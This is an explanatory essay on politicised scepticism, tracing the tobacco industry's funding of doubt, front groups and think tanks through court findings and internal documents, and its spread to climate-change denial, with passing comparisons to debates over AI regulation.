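# Politicised scepticism as an industry strategy: tobacco, climate and AI, and the role of funded think tanks

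## What is politicised scepticism, and how does it differ from honest doubt?

Politicised scepticism is doubt that people voice in public for some purpose other than finding out what is true. In its best-documented form, evidence builds up that an industry's product is harmful, and the industry pays for arguments that the evidence is still too weak to act on. American tobacco companies began doing this in the 1950s, and historians have since described the same conduct in disputes over acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals. Many of these arguments reach the public through research institutes, policy organisations and citizens' groups that look independent of the companies behind them. The comparison now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), for example, sets recent remarks about AI regulation beside older ones in defence of tobacco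 and fossil fuels.

One hypothesis about smoking has been used to express both honest and politicised doubt. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), a letter to *Nature*, that Britain's Medical Research Council was treating the association between smoking and lung cancer almost as if it proved a cause. He proposed what became known as the constitutional hypothesis, that some people may be born with both an inclination to smoke and a susceptibility to the disease. If so, giving up cigarettes would not protect them.

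Identical twins can be used to test the hypothesis because they share their genes. If it is right, a twin who smokes should die no earlier than one who does not. Kaprio and Koskenvuo (1990), in *Cigarette Smoking As a Cause of Lung Cancer and Coronary Heart Disease*, followed Finnish pairs in which only one twin smoked regularly. Among 143 pairs of identical brothers in which one was a current smoker in 1975, the smoker was the first or only one to die over the next twelve years in 13 pairs, and the non-smoker in one. The Finnish data included too few lung cancer deaths to judge from, but adding Swedish data brought the count among identical twins to six smokers and no non-smokers. Kaprio and Koskenvuo rejected the hypothesis, though their numbers were small and the women in the Finnish study showed no significant difference in overall deaths. Still, the test could have come out the other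 way, as an earlier one did. A Danish study of 1,584 pairs found no overall difference in mortality, and Kaprio and Koskenvuo report that result before their own.

Tobacco companies, by contrast, cited the hypothesis to argue that cigarettes did not cause lung cancer, as Hall notes in *Will Nicotine Genetics and a Nicotine Vaccine Prevent Cigarette Smoking* (2005). The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had advised the companies to call for more research instead of denying the findings, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*. Company lawyers looked for academics whose work would let the industry describe the evidence as inconclusive. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), a comparison of tobacco and technology companies' dealings with universities, mentions research into whether keeping pet birds, rather than smoking, raised the risk of lung disease. The industry also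 set aside money for researchers who would testify for it at legislative hearings.

### Baum's definitions

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum defines politicised scepticism as publicly expressing scepticism to achieve something other than a better understanding of the topic. Intellectual scepticism seeks that understanding and is essential to scholarship. Baum directs the institute, which studies extreme risks, including those from AI, so he is a participant in the AI debate himself. He uses the term "risk-profit politicised scepticism" when the technology or product in question is both risky and profitable. He also describes another variety, in which AI researchers seem to play down grand predictions about their field to protect its reputation and funding.

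The usual argument in defence of a profitable product that may be harmful, known as the tobacco strategy, is that the science of the risk is unsettled and government should therefore not regulate the product yet. Someone can accept the premise and reject the conclusion, because if uncertainty were enough to rule out regulation, governments would regulate very little. Project Syndicate's *Manufacturing Scientific Uncertainty* points out that absolute certainty about the causes of disease is rarely available, and that scientists have to recommend protective measures from imperfect studies.

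The definitions depend on intention, so they are hard for an outsider to apply. Baum warns that the line is not always clear and that one statement can have both intellectual and political motives. Fisher's case shows the difficulty. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) quotes an account of why he may have persisted. According to that account, he had just retired and had little to do, his views on lung cancer brought him a good deal of public attention, and he believed that medical research neglected genetics. His belief about genetics is an intellectual reason, while wanting attention is neither an intellectual reason nor a plan to delay regulation.

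### The parts of the pattern

Risk-profit politicised scepticism typically involves a funder whose interests regulation threatens, a body that looks independent, publications that cast doubt, and a policy that would benefit the funder. For example, *The Policy Dystopia Model* repeats a suggestion that Coca-Cola funded a group of scientists, the Global Energy Balance Network, to promote the unsupported view that exercise matters more than diet for a healthy weight. If the public and legislators accept that view, the case for taxing or restricting sugary drinks weakens.

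Each of these parts is ordinary by itself. Nearly every business faces some rule it would rather avoid, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that publishes a guide to corporate disinformation, states that most companies do not engage in disinformation. Universities and charities take corporate money for work that nobody disputes. Scientific journals exist partly to publish doubts about earlier findings. Somebody profits from almost any government decision, including the good ones. Showing that doubt is politicised therefore requires evidence that the funder paid for it because it would help to secure the policy.

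Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, looked for common features in five well-known cases. Three were industries (tobacco, coal and sugar), one was Syngenta, the maker of the weedkiller atrazine, and one was the Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank that disputed the science of global warming, together with its associated scientists. They listed 28 tactics, of which five turned up in every case:

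- attacking the design of unwelcome studies
- recruiting reputable people
- misrepresenting data
- using exaggerated or absolute language
- influencing government

All five groups had money to spend and gained financially from the doubt. Only three tried to hide their involvement, so concealment is common but not essential.

Goldberg and Vandenberg are careful about what a single tactic proves, because public health advocates with strong evidence also sometimes exaggerate and hold one-sided conferences. Suppressing a finding is therefore stronger evidence than hosting a conference, and several tactics together are stronger evidence than one. They picked organisations whose conduct was already well documented and did not examine a comparison group with a clean record. Their list of tactics is therefore a good description of what known offenders did, but it can't be used to estimate how often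 honest organisations do the same things. They also acknowledge that they had to infer intention in some places, and that the case studies depended heavily on internal papers that companies handed over in lawsuits.

### Motive and truth

A claim can serve a political purpose and still be true. The tobacco industry's appeal to heredity was partly right. Hall, who supports strict tobacco control, writes that many of its advocates regard any discussion of the genetics of smoking as anathema because of how the industry used Fisher. But he thinks it would be unwise to ignore evidence that genes influence who starts smoking and who continues. The *Systematic review of the relationship between family history and lung cancer risk* found roughly double the risk of lung cancer in people with a family history of the disease, and a raised risk even among those who had never smoked, though a shared environment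 may account for some of this. Heredity may well matter, but that does not mean cigarettes are harmless.

Epidemiologists rejected that conclusion without needing to know who was paying whom. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, they dropped the constitutional hypothesis in the 1950s because of trends over time. Lung cancer had become more common within a few decades, after smoking became widespread, and a population's genes do not change that fast. The twin studies came too late to influence the debate.

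Exposing a funder therefore does not refute an argument. Goldberg and Vandenberg include personal attacks on opponents in their list of tactics and class them as a logical fallacy. Saying "industry pays her" instead of answering her argument is the same fallacy. Knowing the motive does give readers a reason to ask what the funder left out, and to put less trust in a summary of the evidence that they cannot check. On AI, Baum similarly accepts that the sceptics may be right and that even politicised scepticism might help to prevent a counterproductive regulation.

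### Lying, lobbying, bias and shared belief

The strategy does not require false statements. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, describe it as sharing independent research that happens to support the industry's position, and funding more research while publishing the results selectively. Every study in such a campaign could be accurate. Company statements can be just as careful. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* quotes British American Tobacco in 2003 as stating that the causes of lung cancer and heart disease "are complex", which is hard to fault, and that science had not established the mechanism.

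Baum's term "politicised scepticism" is broader than the more familiar "manufactured doubt". Goldberg and Vandenberg define manufactured doubt as the deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda, often for financial benefit. Politicised scepticism also covers accurate statements that someone has selected and paid for, for a political purpose.

Companies also lobby openly, which differs from politicised scepticism because the audience knows whose interest is involved. When a cigarette company tells legislators in its own name that a tax is too high, they can allow for its interest. If a professor or citizens' group funded by the company makes the same argument, legislators can't do this unless they know about the funding.

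People also play down risks without being paid to. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which catalogues people's reasons for dismissing dangers from AI, separates conflicts of interest from optimism bias (the belief that misfortune is less likely to happen to oneself than to others), confirmation bias and a poor grasp of the research. Journalists and officials may repeat an industry's claims in good faith. Goldberg and Vandenberg call such people perpetuators of doubt, and reserve "manufacturers" for those who manipulate the information in the first place.

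Shared ideology is the hardest to separate out, because the tobacco strategy has usually combined industry interests with people who oppose regulation on principle. A scholar who distrusts government may have held the same opinion for twenty years before a company offered a grant. *The Grey Hoodie Project* says that the tobacco campaign's organisers sought out academics who were already sceptical, funded them and amplified what they said, which emboldened them and produced new sceptics. A researcher's findings may therefore match a funder's interests because the funder chose someone who already agreed. Since a company can make political use of a researcher's intellectual doubt, it makes more sense to apply Baum's terms to particular statements and campaigns than to people.

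### Why independence is worth paying for

The bodies that carry these arguments differ in how openly they represent their funders. A think tank publishes policy research and presents itself as independent of those it writes about. A front group also appears independent, but was set up or is directed by an interest it does not openly represent. A trade association openly represents the companies that pay its dues. Two other types are specific to the United States. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that may campaign on policy without publishing its donors' names. A super PAC (political action committee) may spend without limit on elections but must name its direct donors.

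Scientific American's *What Can Be Done about Pseudoskepticism?* describes a front group called "Citizens for Fire Safety", which chemical and tobacco companies created and partly financed in response to house fires started by cigarettes. The tobacco industry wanted regulators to focus on flame retardants in furniture instead of the cigarette. "You have to fireproof the world around the cigarette", one memo reads. A cigarette maker would have found it awkward to ask for this in its own name.

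Scientists are even more useful to industry. Goldberg and Vandenberg found that recruiting reputable people was one of the few tactics used on every audience they considered: researchers, politicians, the public and the courts. *The Grey Hoodie Project* reports that Philip Morris International searched covertly for European scientists with no previous connection to tobacco companies who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. Funding can also help a company's reputation when it is given openly. *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, a *Science* article of the 1990s, reports that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* urged medical schools and researchers to refuse all tobacco funding, including grants that universities accepted openly, because taking it gave the companies "an appearance of credibility". A journal may print the funder's name, but people who learn of the finding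 from a newspaper or at a hearing may never see it.

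## How did the tobacco industry build the strategy?

US cigarette companies built the strategy in two stages. In 1954 they jointly founded a research committee that openly paid scientists and, in its publicity, questioned the link between smoking and cancer. By the late 1980s they were also fighting restrictions on second-hand smoke, relying more on consultants, citizens' groups and think tanks that did not appear to speak for them. Lawsuits and whistleblowers later brought to light company letters and plans from the time, which document much of this work.

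### The evidence by 1953

The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper on smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and a 1950 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the association, as *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts. Researchers at the time usually compared the smoking habits of patients with and without lung cancer. Such comparisons could not rule out heredity as an explanation, an objection Fisher later raised. In 1953 Ernst Wynder and his colleagues painted tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice, and many of the mice developed cancers. Mouse skin is an imperfect substitute for a human lung, but heredity was a poor explanation for the result because the researchers chose which mice got the tar.

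Some scientists remained unconvinced. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, her ruling in the US government's fraud case against the companies, Judge Kessler (2006) found that the evidence grew from 1953 but produced no consensus until 1964, when the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, published a report on smoking. A doctor who questioned the link in 1954 could therefore have been expressing intellectual scepticism. The companies are harder to defend, because Kessler found that by 1953 they saw a need to act together against the evidence, and that before 1964 they acknowledged among themselves that it was growing.

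### The Frank Statement

In December 1953 the heads of several large cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Its head, John Hill, convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than avoiding it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and announced it on 4 January 1954 in a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". The advertisement ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans, according to *Jan. 4, 1954*, a note preserved among the industry's papers. Fourteen tobacco companies and trade associations sponsored the advertisement.

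The text, which PBS reproduced, began with the mouse experiments and replied that eminent doctors and scientists had questioned their significance. It then attributed four points to "distinguished authorities":

- research indicated many possible causes of lung cancer
- the authorities did not agree on the cause
- there was no proof that cigarette smoking was one of the causes
- the statistics could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life

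The first point is still true, but smoking can be the largest of a disease's many causes. The second was fair in 1954. Whether the third was right depends on how much evidence counts as proof. The fourth was the weakest. Many changes in modern life might explain rising national cancer rates, but the studies had compared smokers with non-smokers who lived through the same changes.

None of this required the companies to invent a finding. They went further in describing their own beliefs and priorities, calling people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and saying they believed their products were not injurious. They also promised to support research. Readers in 1954 could not check whether the companies were sincere. That became possible only decades later, through the companies' internal papers.

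### What the research committee paid for

The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research and lasted until the industry's 1998 settlement with US states. It may have borrowed from the research foundation that the sugar industry had formed in 1943. In 1954 the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* suggests that Hockett could have passed on what the sugar industry had learned about managing science. His career makes that plausible but does not establish that he did so.

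A scientific advisory board reviewed ordinary grants, which supported a good deal of respectable work, much of it on the basic biology of cancer and other diseases. Sound research could still be useful to the companies. A spokesman could present a discovery about heredity, for example, as further evidence that lung cancer has many causes and that scientists needed more time. The grant holder did not have to agree with this use of the work, or even know about it.

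Funding research also let the companies say they were keeping their promise. While studies were under way, they could ask the public to wait for the results. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* describes the committee's research as a means of deflecting attention from the harms of tobacco. This judgement concerns the programme as a whole and does not imply that individual grant holders did poor or dishonest work.

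The council had a second route, called "special projects", for research that the industry wanted for its own purposes. These projects did not need the advisory board's approval on scientific merit. The companies' lawyers helped choose the researchers and topics, considering what might help in a lawsuit or before a legislative committee. Kessler examined the lawyers' role in these projects alongside the industry's efforts to develop expert witnesses. She also examined grants to institutions and several "special accounts" through which lawyers paid for research.

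A scientific board with a reputation to protect might fund a study that turned out badly for the companies. A lawyer preparing a defence looks for evidence and witnesses to support it, and has no professional reason to commission research that could weaken it. When a lawyer had helped to select a project, the resulting paper might credit the Council for Tobacco Research, and few readers would know about the lawyer's role.

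The industry also used scholarship outside medicine. The first book it sponsored appeared in 1960 and brought favourable press coverage, according to *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes*. By the 1970s the companies were covertly funding social scientists and others to start arguments about the benefits of smoking and question its costs to society.

### The 1969 memo

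By then the companies could no longer point to a divided medical profession. In 1957 Surgeon General Leroy Burney said that "excessive" smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and he later dropped the word "excessive", according to AJMC's *Surgeon General's Smoking and Health Turns 50*. His successor, Luther Terry, published the report of a ten-member committee in January 1964. After a 14-month study, the committee concluded that smoking was causally related to lung cancer in men and that its effect far outweighed all other factors, according to CSTS's *Blowing Smoke*.

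In 1969 staff at Brown and Williamson, the US subsidiary of British American Tobacco, drafted a proposal for publicity about smoking and health. "Doubt is our product," they wrote, since it was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and of establishing a controversy. Writers on other industries have quoted the memo ever since, because it states the purpose so briefly. The staff wanted doubt for its effect on public opinion and did not describe it as a conclusion from the evidence, which closely fits Baum's definition of politicised scepticism.

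On its own, the memo would be weak evidence about the whole industry, because it came from one company's publicity staff and was a proposal that executives might have ignored. Earlier papers by tobacco company scientists make it stronger evidence. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three scientists from British tobacco companies, one of them from British American Tobacco, toured the United States to talk to researchers inside and outside the industry. They reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed that smoking caused lung cancer.

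These reports came 16 and 11 years before the memo. They show that industry scientists were telling their employers that the evidence pointed towards harm. Neither report is a laboratory proof that a company suppressed, because Teague was writing about an association that he took seriously and the British visitors were recording other people's opinions. Kessler also found that from the 1950s the companies jointly denied and distorted a link that they recognised in their internal documents.

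### Second-hand smoke and the search for outside voices

Evidence that second-hand smoke harmed bystanders was a new threat to the tobacco companies. They had often presented smoking as a risk that adults chose to take, but a waiter or colleague breathing other people's smoke had not chosen it. The evidence therefore strengthened the case for banning smoking at work and in public places.

Philip Morris responded in 1988 with a plan called the Whitecoat Project. Rampton and Stauber, in *How Big Tobacco Helped Create "the Junkman"*, quote its four goals, which included rolling back smoking restrictions and reversing the "misconception" that second-hand smoke was harmful. Consultants and contract laboratories would generate a body of knowledge, which the company would then publicise. The law firm Covington & Burling would run the project and act as a "legal buffer" between Philip Morris and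 the scientists. The planners had decided what the research should persuade people of before anyone carried it out.

*A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes the company's global strategy, which called for regional teams of "independent" experts under a coordinating scientist and American lawyers. In Southeast Asia, tobacco companies recruited researchers from five countries and paid them through Covington & Burling. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* reports that the companies encouraged these consultants to seek assignments from government bodies, which would make the group more credible. The consultants attended at least 34 conferences between 1988 and 1990.

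In the United States, the main obstacle was the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which published a report in 1993 linking second-hand smoke to cancer. A Philip Morris strategist thought the agency's credibility was "defeatable", but not on the basis of second-hand smoke alone, so the company needed to bring together everyone else who had a dispute with the EPA. Rampton and Stauber report that staff at APCO Associates, a public relations firm, proposed to do this by linking tobacco with more "politically correct" products. According to Tobacco Tactics' *APCO Associates*, APCO had grown into a public relations firm by serving Philip Morris.

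Philip Morris conceived The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC) and was its main funder, budgeting $880,000 for it in 1994. APCO organised the coalition for a monthly retainer of $37,500 plus expenses. Garrey Carruthers, a former governor of New Mexico, became its spokesman, and APCO set aside $5,000 a month to pay him.

APCO Associates' *Revised Plan for the Public Launching of TASSC (Through 1993)* (1993) called for the coalition to become a credible source for reporters who questioned the validity of scientific studies, and to prepare a grassroots campaign that would help Philip Morris "with its issues nationally and in target states". The first criterion for choosing where to launch was whether Philip Morris had plans for the state in 1994. Carruthers and other speakers would tour smaller cities before approaching Washington or New York, because APCO wanted to avoid "cynical"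 reporters and expected less scrutiny of its messages elsewhere. The tour options ranged from about $59,000 for three cities to about $91,000 for eight.

New members were to receive an "empowerment kit" with key messages, prepared questions and answers, and suggested text for opinion articles. The plan does not call for telling members who was paying. Some of the companies that joined may have known or guessed, or been told in conversation. But any members who believed they were joining a grassroots campaign would have been repeating text from a firm on retainer to Philip Morris.

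News releases gave the public a fuller but misleading description of TASSC, calling it a "grassroots-based, not-for-profit watchdog group" of scientists and representatives of universities, independent organisations and industry. When a Denver radio station asked who was financing it, Carruthers avoided the question and said, "We don't want to be caught being a crusader for a single industry". Philip Morris prepared its staff for the same question. They would not deny that the company was a sponsor, but they would not say how much it gave and would refer callers to a TASSC telephone line that an APCO employee answered.

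Rampton and Stauber are hostile sources who wrote for a newsletter critical of the public relations industry. But their account rests on quotations from company papers, and APCO's own plan confirms several of them. *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (Ong and Glantz, 2001) also draws on industry documents and likewise concludes that Philip Morris brought in other industries and issues to obscure its role.

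TASSC attracted support from executives at companies such as Exxon, General Motors, Dow Chemical and Procter & Gamble. Many of its releases criticised rules on asbestos, dioxin and radon without mentioning tobacco, and the group organised letters against limits on industrial activities linked to global warming. This breadth gave the coalition some common ground, since all these businesses had reasons to dislike strict regulation. It also made the tobacco message look like one example of a general problem with government science. One TASSC advertisement quoted the former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop, who had defended the pesticide Alar, and then dismissed the evidence on second-hand smoke. A casual reader could have taken Koop for an ally on both subjects, although he was a prominent critic of second-hand smoke.

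The slogan "sound science" was hard to oppose. In Europe, Philip Morris promoted "Good Epidemiology Practices", a set of standards that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had first proposed, according to UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001). Such rules are valuable in principle, and many that the industry favoured resembled what careful researchers already did. The danger was in setting a threshold that individual studies of second-hand smoke could rarely meet, then treating that failure as a reason for governments to do nothing.

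### Tobacco money and free-market think tanks

Unlike TASSC, most of the think tanks that tobacco companies supported already existed and had their own reasons for opposing regulation. The Atlas Network, founded in 1981 as the Atlas Economic Research Foundation, links several hundred free-market organisations and gives many of them grants and training. Smith, Thompson and Lee (2016), in *The atlas network*, searched documents from 1990 to 2000 in the tobacco archive for the names of the network's 155 US partners. They found 57, or 37 per cent, that had received tobacco money or that companies had listed as allies or partners in policy campaigns.

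Their summary describes all 57 organisations as funded, but this is a slight overstatement because the accompanying table records no grant for six of the organisations it lists. They searched for organisations that belonged to the Atlas network later, so their figure is not the share of Atlas's partners at the time. But the archive is incomplete and may omit grants that companies made.

In 1994 James Bennett, an economics professor at George Mason University, wrote to R.J. Reynolds about *Unhealthy Charities*, a book he had co-written, and his plans for another, *Cancer Scam*. He asked for the $100,000 payment to go through Atlas. The books accused health charities and government cancer programmes of spending public money on politics, while tobacco companies were campaigning against federal funding for tobacco control. Newspapers including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*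 reviewed the books, but Smith and colleagues found no review that mentioned the industry connection.

Philip Morris gave Atlas $275,000 in 1994 for "Tobacco Issues Management", and company staff later described Atlas as a "strategic ally". In 1999 Philip Morris drew up a list of actions against the federal lawsuit. The list included the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, alongside opinion articles, media work and policy briefs. The company gave Cato $100,000 that year.

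In 1999 Joe Bast, the president of the Heartland Institute, wrote to Philip Morris to thank the company for $30,000 the year before and ask for $35,000 more. He argued that Heartland did "many things that benefit PM's bottom line" and mentioned its publications on tobacco, including his own defence of the Joe Camel cartoon. The Philip Morris manager he wrote to sat on Heartland's board. Heartland has stated that it does not promote policy ideas for money. The letter shows that Bast used the work's value to Philip Morris as a reason for the company to pay, but it does not disprove Heartland's statement, because he may have believed everything he published about tobacco.

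The think tanks usually reply that they and the companies agree. When critics accused the Adam Smith Institute in London of representing tobacco interests, it answered that its report on smoking and taxes reflected its "free market, libertarian principles". In 2013 it told a newspaper that 3 per cent of its funding came from tobacco firms and that it capped private donations, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Adam Smith Institute*. Imperial Tobacco said it respected the think tanks' work and shared many of their views.

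Smith and colleagues consider the match between funding and publications more than a coincidence. They are surely right, but the companies may have chosen groups that already agreed with them. The researchers did not compare these think tanks with similar ones that took no tobacco money. They also argue that the companies would not have kept paying for a decade unless the think tanks had influence, but this argument is weak because businesses often keep funding things whose effects they cannot measure.

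Funding still matters when a think tank already agrees with the industry, because it can help the group publish more on a subject, hire people to work on it and reach a larger audience. Tobacco Tactics' *Think Tanks* quotes Michael Prideaux, a former communications director at British American Tobacco, as saying that the libertarian argument reached "people who wouldn't normally take notice of what the tobacco industry say". The companies benefited from the think tanks' independence whether or not they asked for changes to the think tanks' work.

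In 2019 the *Guardian* extended the inquiry to the present and identified at least 106 free-market think tanks that had accepted tobacco donations, opposed tobacco controls recommended by the World Health Organization, or both. Vital Strategies, a health organisation that campaigns for tobacco control, gives this figure in *New report uncovers more than 100 think tanks were paid to promote* and describes all the groups as paid to promote the industry's interests. However, the *Guardian*'s criteria allowed a group to be included without taking any money.

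Some think tanks had opposed plain cigarette packaging, written to regulators in support of new tobacco products or promoted research that the industry had funded. Tobacco Reporter's *Thinking inside the tank* recounts that the think tanks told the newspaper they were fiercely independent, were not swayed by donations and favoured low taxes and light regulation in general. A group's record on other subjects can help test this reply. If it has opposed taxes on fuel, alcohol and sugar for years, its opposition to a tobacco tax needs little further explanation.

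### What the court found about intent

In 1999 the US government brought a civil suit against the major cigarette companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law that Congress had aimed mainly at organised crime. To win, the government had to show a pattern of fraud, and fraud requires an intention to deceive. The judge therefore had to decide whether the companies' statements were accurate and whether the companies had meant to deceive.

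The trial opened in September 2004 and lasted nearly nine months. The government presented 58 live witnesses and more than 10,000 documents, according to the Justice Department account that Tompkins County reproduces. In a 1,683-page opinion, the judge held the companies liable and found a scheme to defraud in "most, but not all" of the areas in the government's complaint.

Her most important finding about the tobacco strategy concerns motive. Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) reproduces her finding that, over roughly fifty years, different companies, at different times, suppressed and terminated scientific research and destroyed documents to maintain their public positions on smoking, to protect themselves against lawsuits and "to avoid regulation which they viewed as harmful". This does not mean that every company did each of these things throughout the period,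 but it states a motive that outsiders usually have to infer. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) records that an appeals court later upheld the district court's findings in part, and that the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals from either side in June 2010.

The industry's internal documents are the main reason this is the best-proved case of risk-profit politicised scepticism. Researchers published the first study based on them in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. The archive at the University of California, San Francisco, now holds millions of documents, and the court required the companies to keep disclosing them until 2021. Historians can compare what a company told the public with what its scientists were writing in the same years, and follow a project from the planning memo to the invoice. The companies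 also had the incentive and the money to challenge the government's reading of the documents in court.

The papers include a 1989 planning document prepared for a large British-based tobacco company. It shows that the industry knew voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing were ineffective, but promoted these seemingly cooperative measures to governments partly to avoid binding rules.

The archive is incomplete because the companies withheld, destroyed or blacked out some papers, and most of the available ones date from before 2003. Smith and colleagues could therefore document the think tanks' tobacco funding far better for the 1990s than for the decade in which they were writing. Atlas's annual reports for 2016 and 2018 show money from British American Tobacco, but the network stopped listing its donors in 2019, according to *Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO's Consultative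 Processes*.

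## How did the strategy pass to climate change, and what did think tanks do there?

The tobacco strategy reached the climate debate partly through people and organisations that had worked for cigarette companies. Two physicists with tobacco ties became prominent critics of climate science, and a representative of Philip Morris's "sound science" coalition helped plan an oil industry campaign in 1998. But coal and electricity companies had adopted a similar approach in 1991, before that coalition existed. Conservative think tanks had ties to most of the books that played down environmental problems, and some of these think tanks were publishing such books before climate change became a major political dispute.

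### People who worked on both

Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, is the clearest personal link between the tobacco and climate campaigns. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how he went to work for R.J. Reynolds in 1979 and helped the company distribute $45 million for medical research. In 1984 he founded the George C. Marshall Institute with two other physicists, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg. The institute began by defending President Reagan's proposed missile shield, and by 1989 it was disputing the evidence on global warming. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the scholars Riley Dunlap and Peter Jacques credit the three founders and a few other scientists with "planting and legitimizing climate-change denial within conservative circles".

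Fred Singer, another physicist, ran a small group called the Science and Environmental Policy Project, which disputed research on global warming. According to Oreskes and Conway, he also co-wrote a report attacking the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over second-hand smoke, with money from the tobacco industry's trade association.

The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC), which Philip Morris had conceived and funded, also moved further into the climate debate. Steve Milloy, who campaigned against what he called "junk science", represented it on the oil industry's planning team in 1998. The phrase spread well beyond him. Herrick and Jamieson examined online news articles from 1995 to 2000 that used it and found an anti-regulation message in 84 per cent.

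These careers show that several critics of climate science had experience of the tobacco dispute, but not that tobacco companies designed the climate campaign. In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Geoffrey Supran, who studies the oil industry's communications, quoted Exxon's aim in 1988–89 to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science and a 1991 strategy of the coal and electricity industries to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". Both read much like Brown and Williamson's memo about doubt, but an industry facing unwelcome evidence has an obvious reason to stress the gaps in it and may not need to learn this from anyone.

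### How companies and think tanks divided the work

Oil companies could dispute the science in their own names or through other channels. The Global Climate Coalition, which companies and trade associations from several industries formed in 1989, openly lobbied for business against binding limits on emissions. Its members had good technical advice. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) quotes a 1995 primer that Mobil co-wrote as part of the coalition. Mobil and its co-writers considered the contrarian theories then circulating and found no convincing argument in them against the standard account of greenhouse warming.

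*Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) provides the most detailed evidence of how industry and think tanks meant to work together. Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil trade association, circulated the draft after a workshop in April 1998. He listed 13 contributors, including staff of Exxon, Chevron and the electricity business Southern Company. Others came from the Marshall Institute, TASSC and several conservative campaign groups. He also listed Candace Crandall of Singer's organisation, though her involvement was later disputed, according to SourceWatch's *Global Climate Science Communications Plan (1998)*.

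The team worried about the Kyoto treaty, which would require rich countries to cut their emissions. Opponents had mostly argued that it would cost too much. The team thought this was a mistake, because it let others portray the United States as putting its own comfort before the good of humanity. Industry had "ceded the science and fought on the economic issues", and the team now wanted to contest the science too.

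They had tested the message through a polling firm, which told 1,100 "informed Americans" that some scientists believed there was not enough evidence of long-term climate change due to human activity. Of those polled, 58 per cent said this made them more likely to oppose the treaty, which showed that doubt would be politically useful.

Under the heading "Victory Will Be Achieved When", the team set out how it would recognise success:

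- "Average citizens 'understand' (recognize) uncertainties in climate science", and this becomes part of the "conventional wisdom"
- the media recognise the uncertainties
- coverage reflects "balance" and treats challenges to the prevailing view as valid
- industry leaders understand the uncertainties and become stronger ambassadors to policymakers
- people who promote the treaty on the basis of the science appear "out of touch with reality"

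All five concern what people believe or how they appear, so the campaign could meet them all even if the uncertainties were smaller than it claimed. The team added that it might never be able to declare victory unless the treaty was defeated and no further initiatives followed. The document is unusually good evidence of politicised scepticism in Baum's sense because it ties the doubt to a policy result.

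The team proposed to raise money from five trade associations, including the Petroleum Institute and the National Mining Association, and from their members. It named five free-market groups, including the Marshall Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the American Legislative Exchange Council, as possible "fund allocators" that would decide who received the money.

The planners wanted to recruit and train five "independent" scientists who had not been prominent in the debate, then offer them to newspapers and radio stations. They also wanted to set up a Global Climate Science Data Center, a non-profit educational foundation with up to 20 respected scientists on its advisory board. Companies and associations with an interest in the climate issue would lend the centre its first staff. It would serve as an alternative to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the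 United Nations body that assesses climate research, and cost $5 million over at least two years. The plan set aside another $600,000 for media work, not counting advertisements, and $300,000 for contact with politicians, business leaders and schoolteachers.

The plan was still a draft, and Walker's covering note shows that the team had not yet found funders. Ten days after the date set for the team's next meeting, a member of the House of Representatives was already attacking the plan in a speech (Congressional Record, 1998). The document is therefore strong evidence of what the team intended but weak evidence of what it later did.

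Some of them may have believed their claims that most "true climate scientists" agreed with them and that nobody knew for sure whether the climate was changing. It is harder to accept that Exxon believed this, because its principal climate scientist had contributed to the chapter of the IPCC's 1995 report that found a "discernible human influence on global climate".

### Who wrote the sceptical books

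Think tanks were useful to such a campaign because they already published on the subject. Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman (2008) tried to measure how much of the sceptical literature came from them. They collected 141 English-language books, published between 1972 and 2005, that denied or played down environmental problems such as climate change, species loss and chemical pollution. For each book, they checked whether a conservative think tank had published it or was publicly affiliated with its author.

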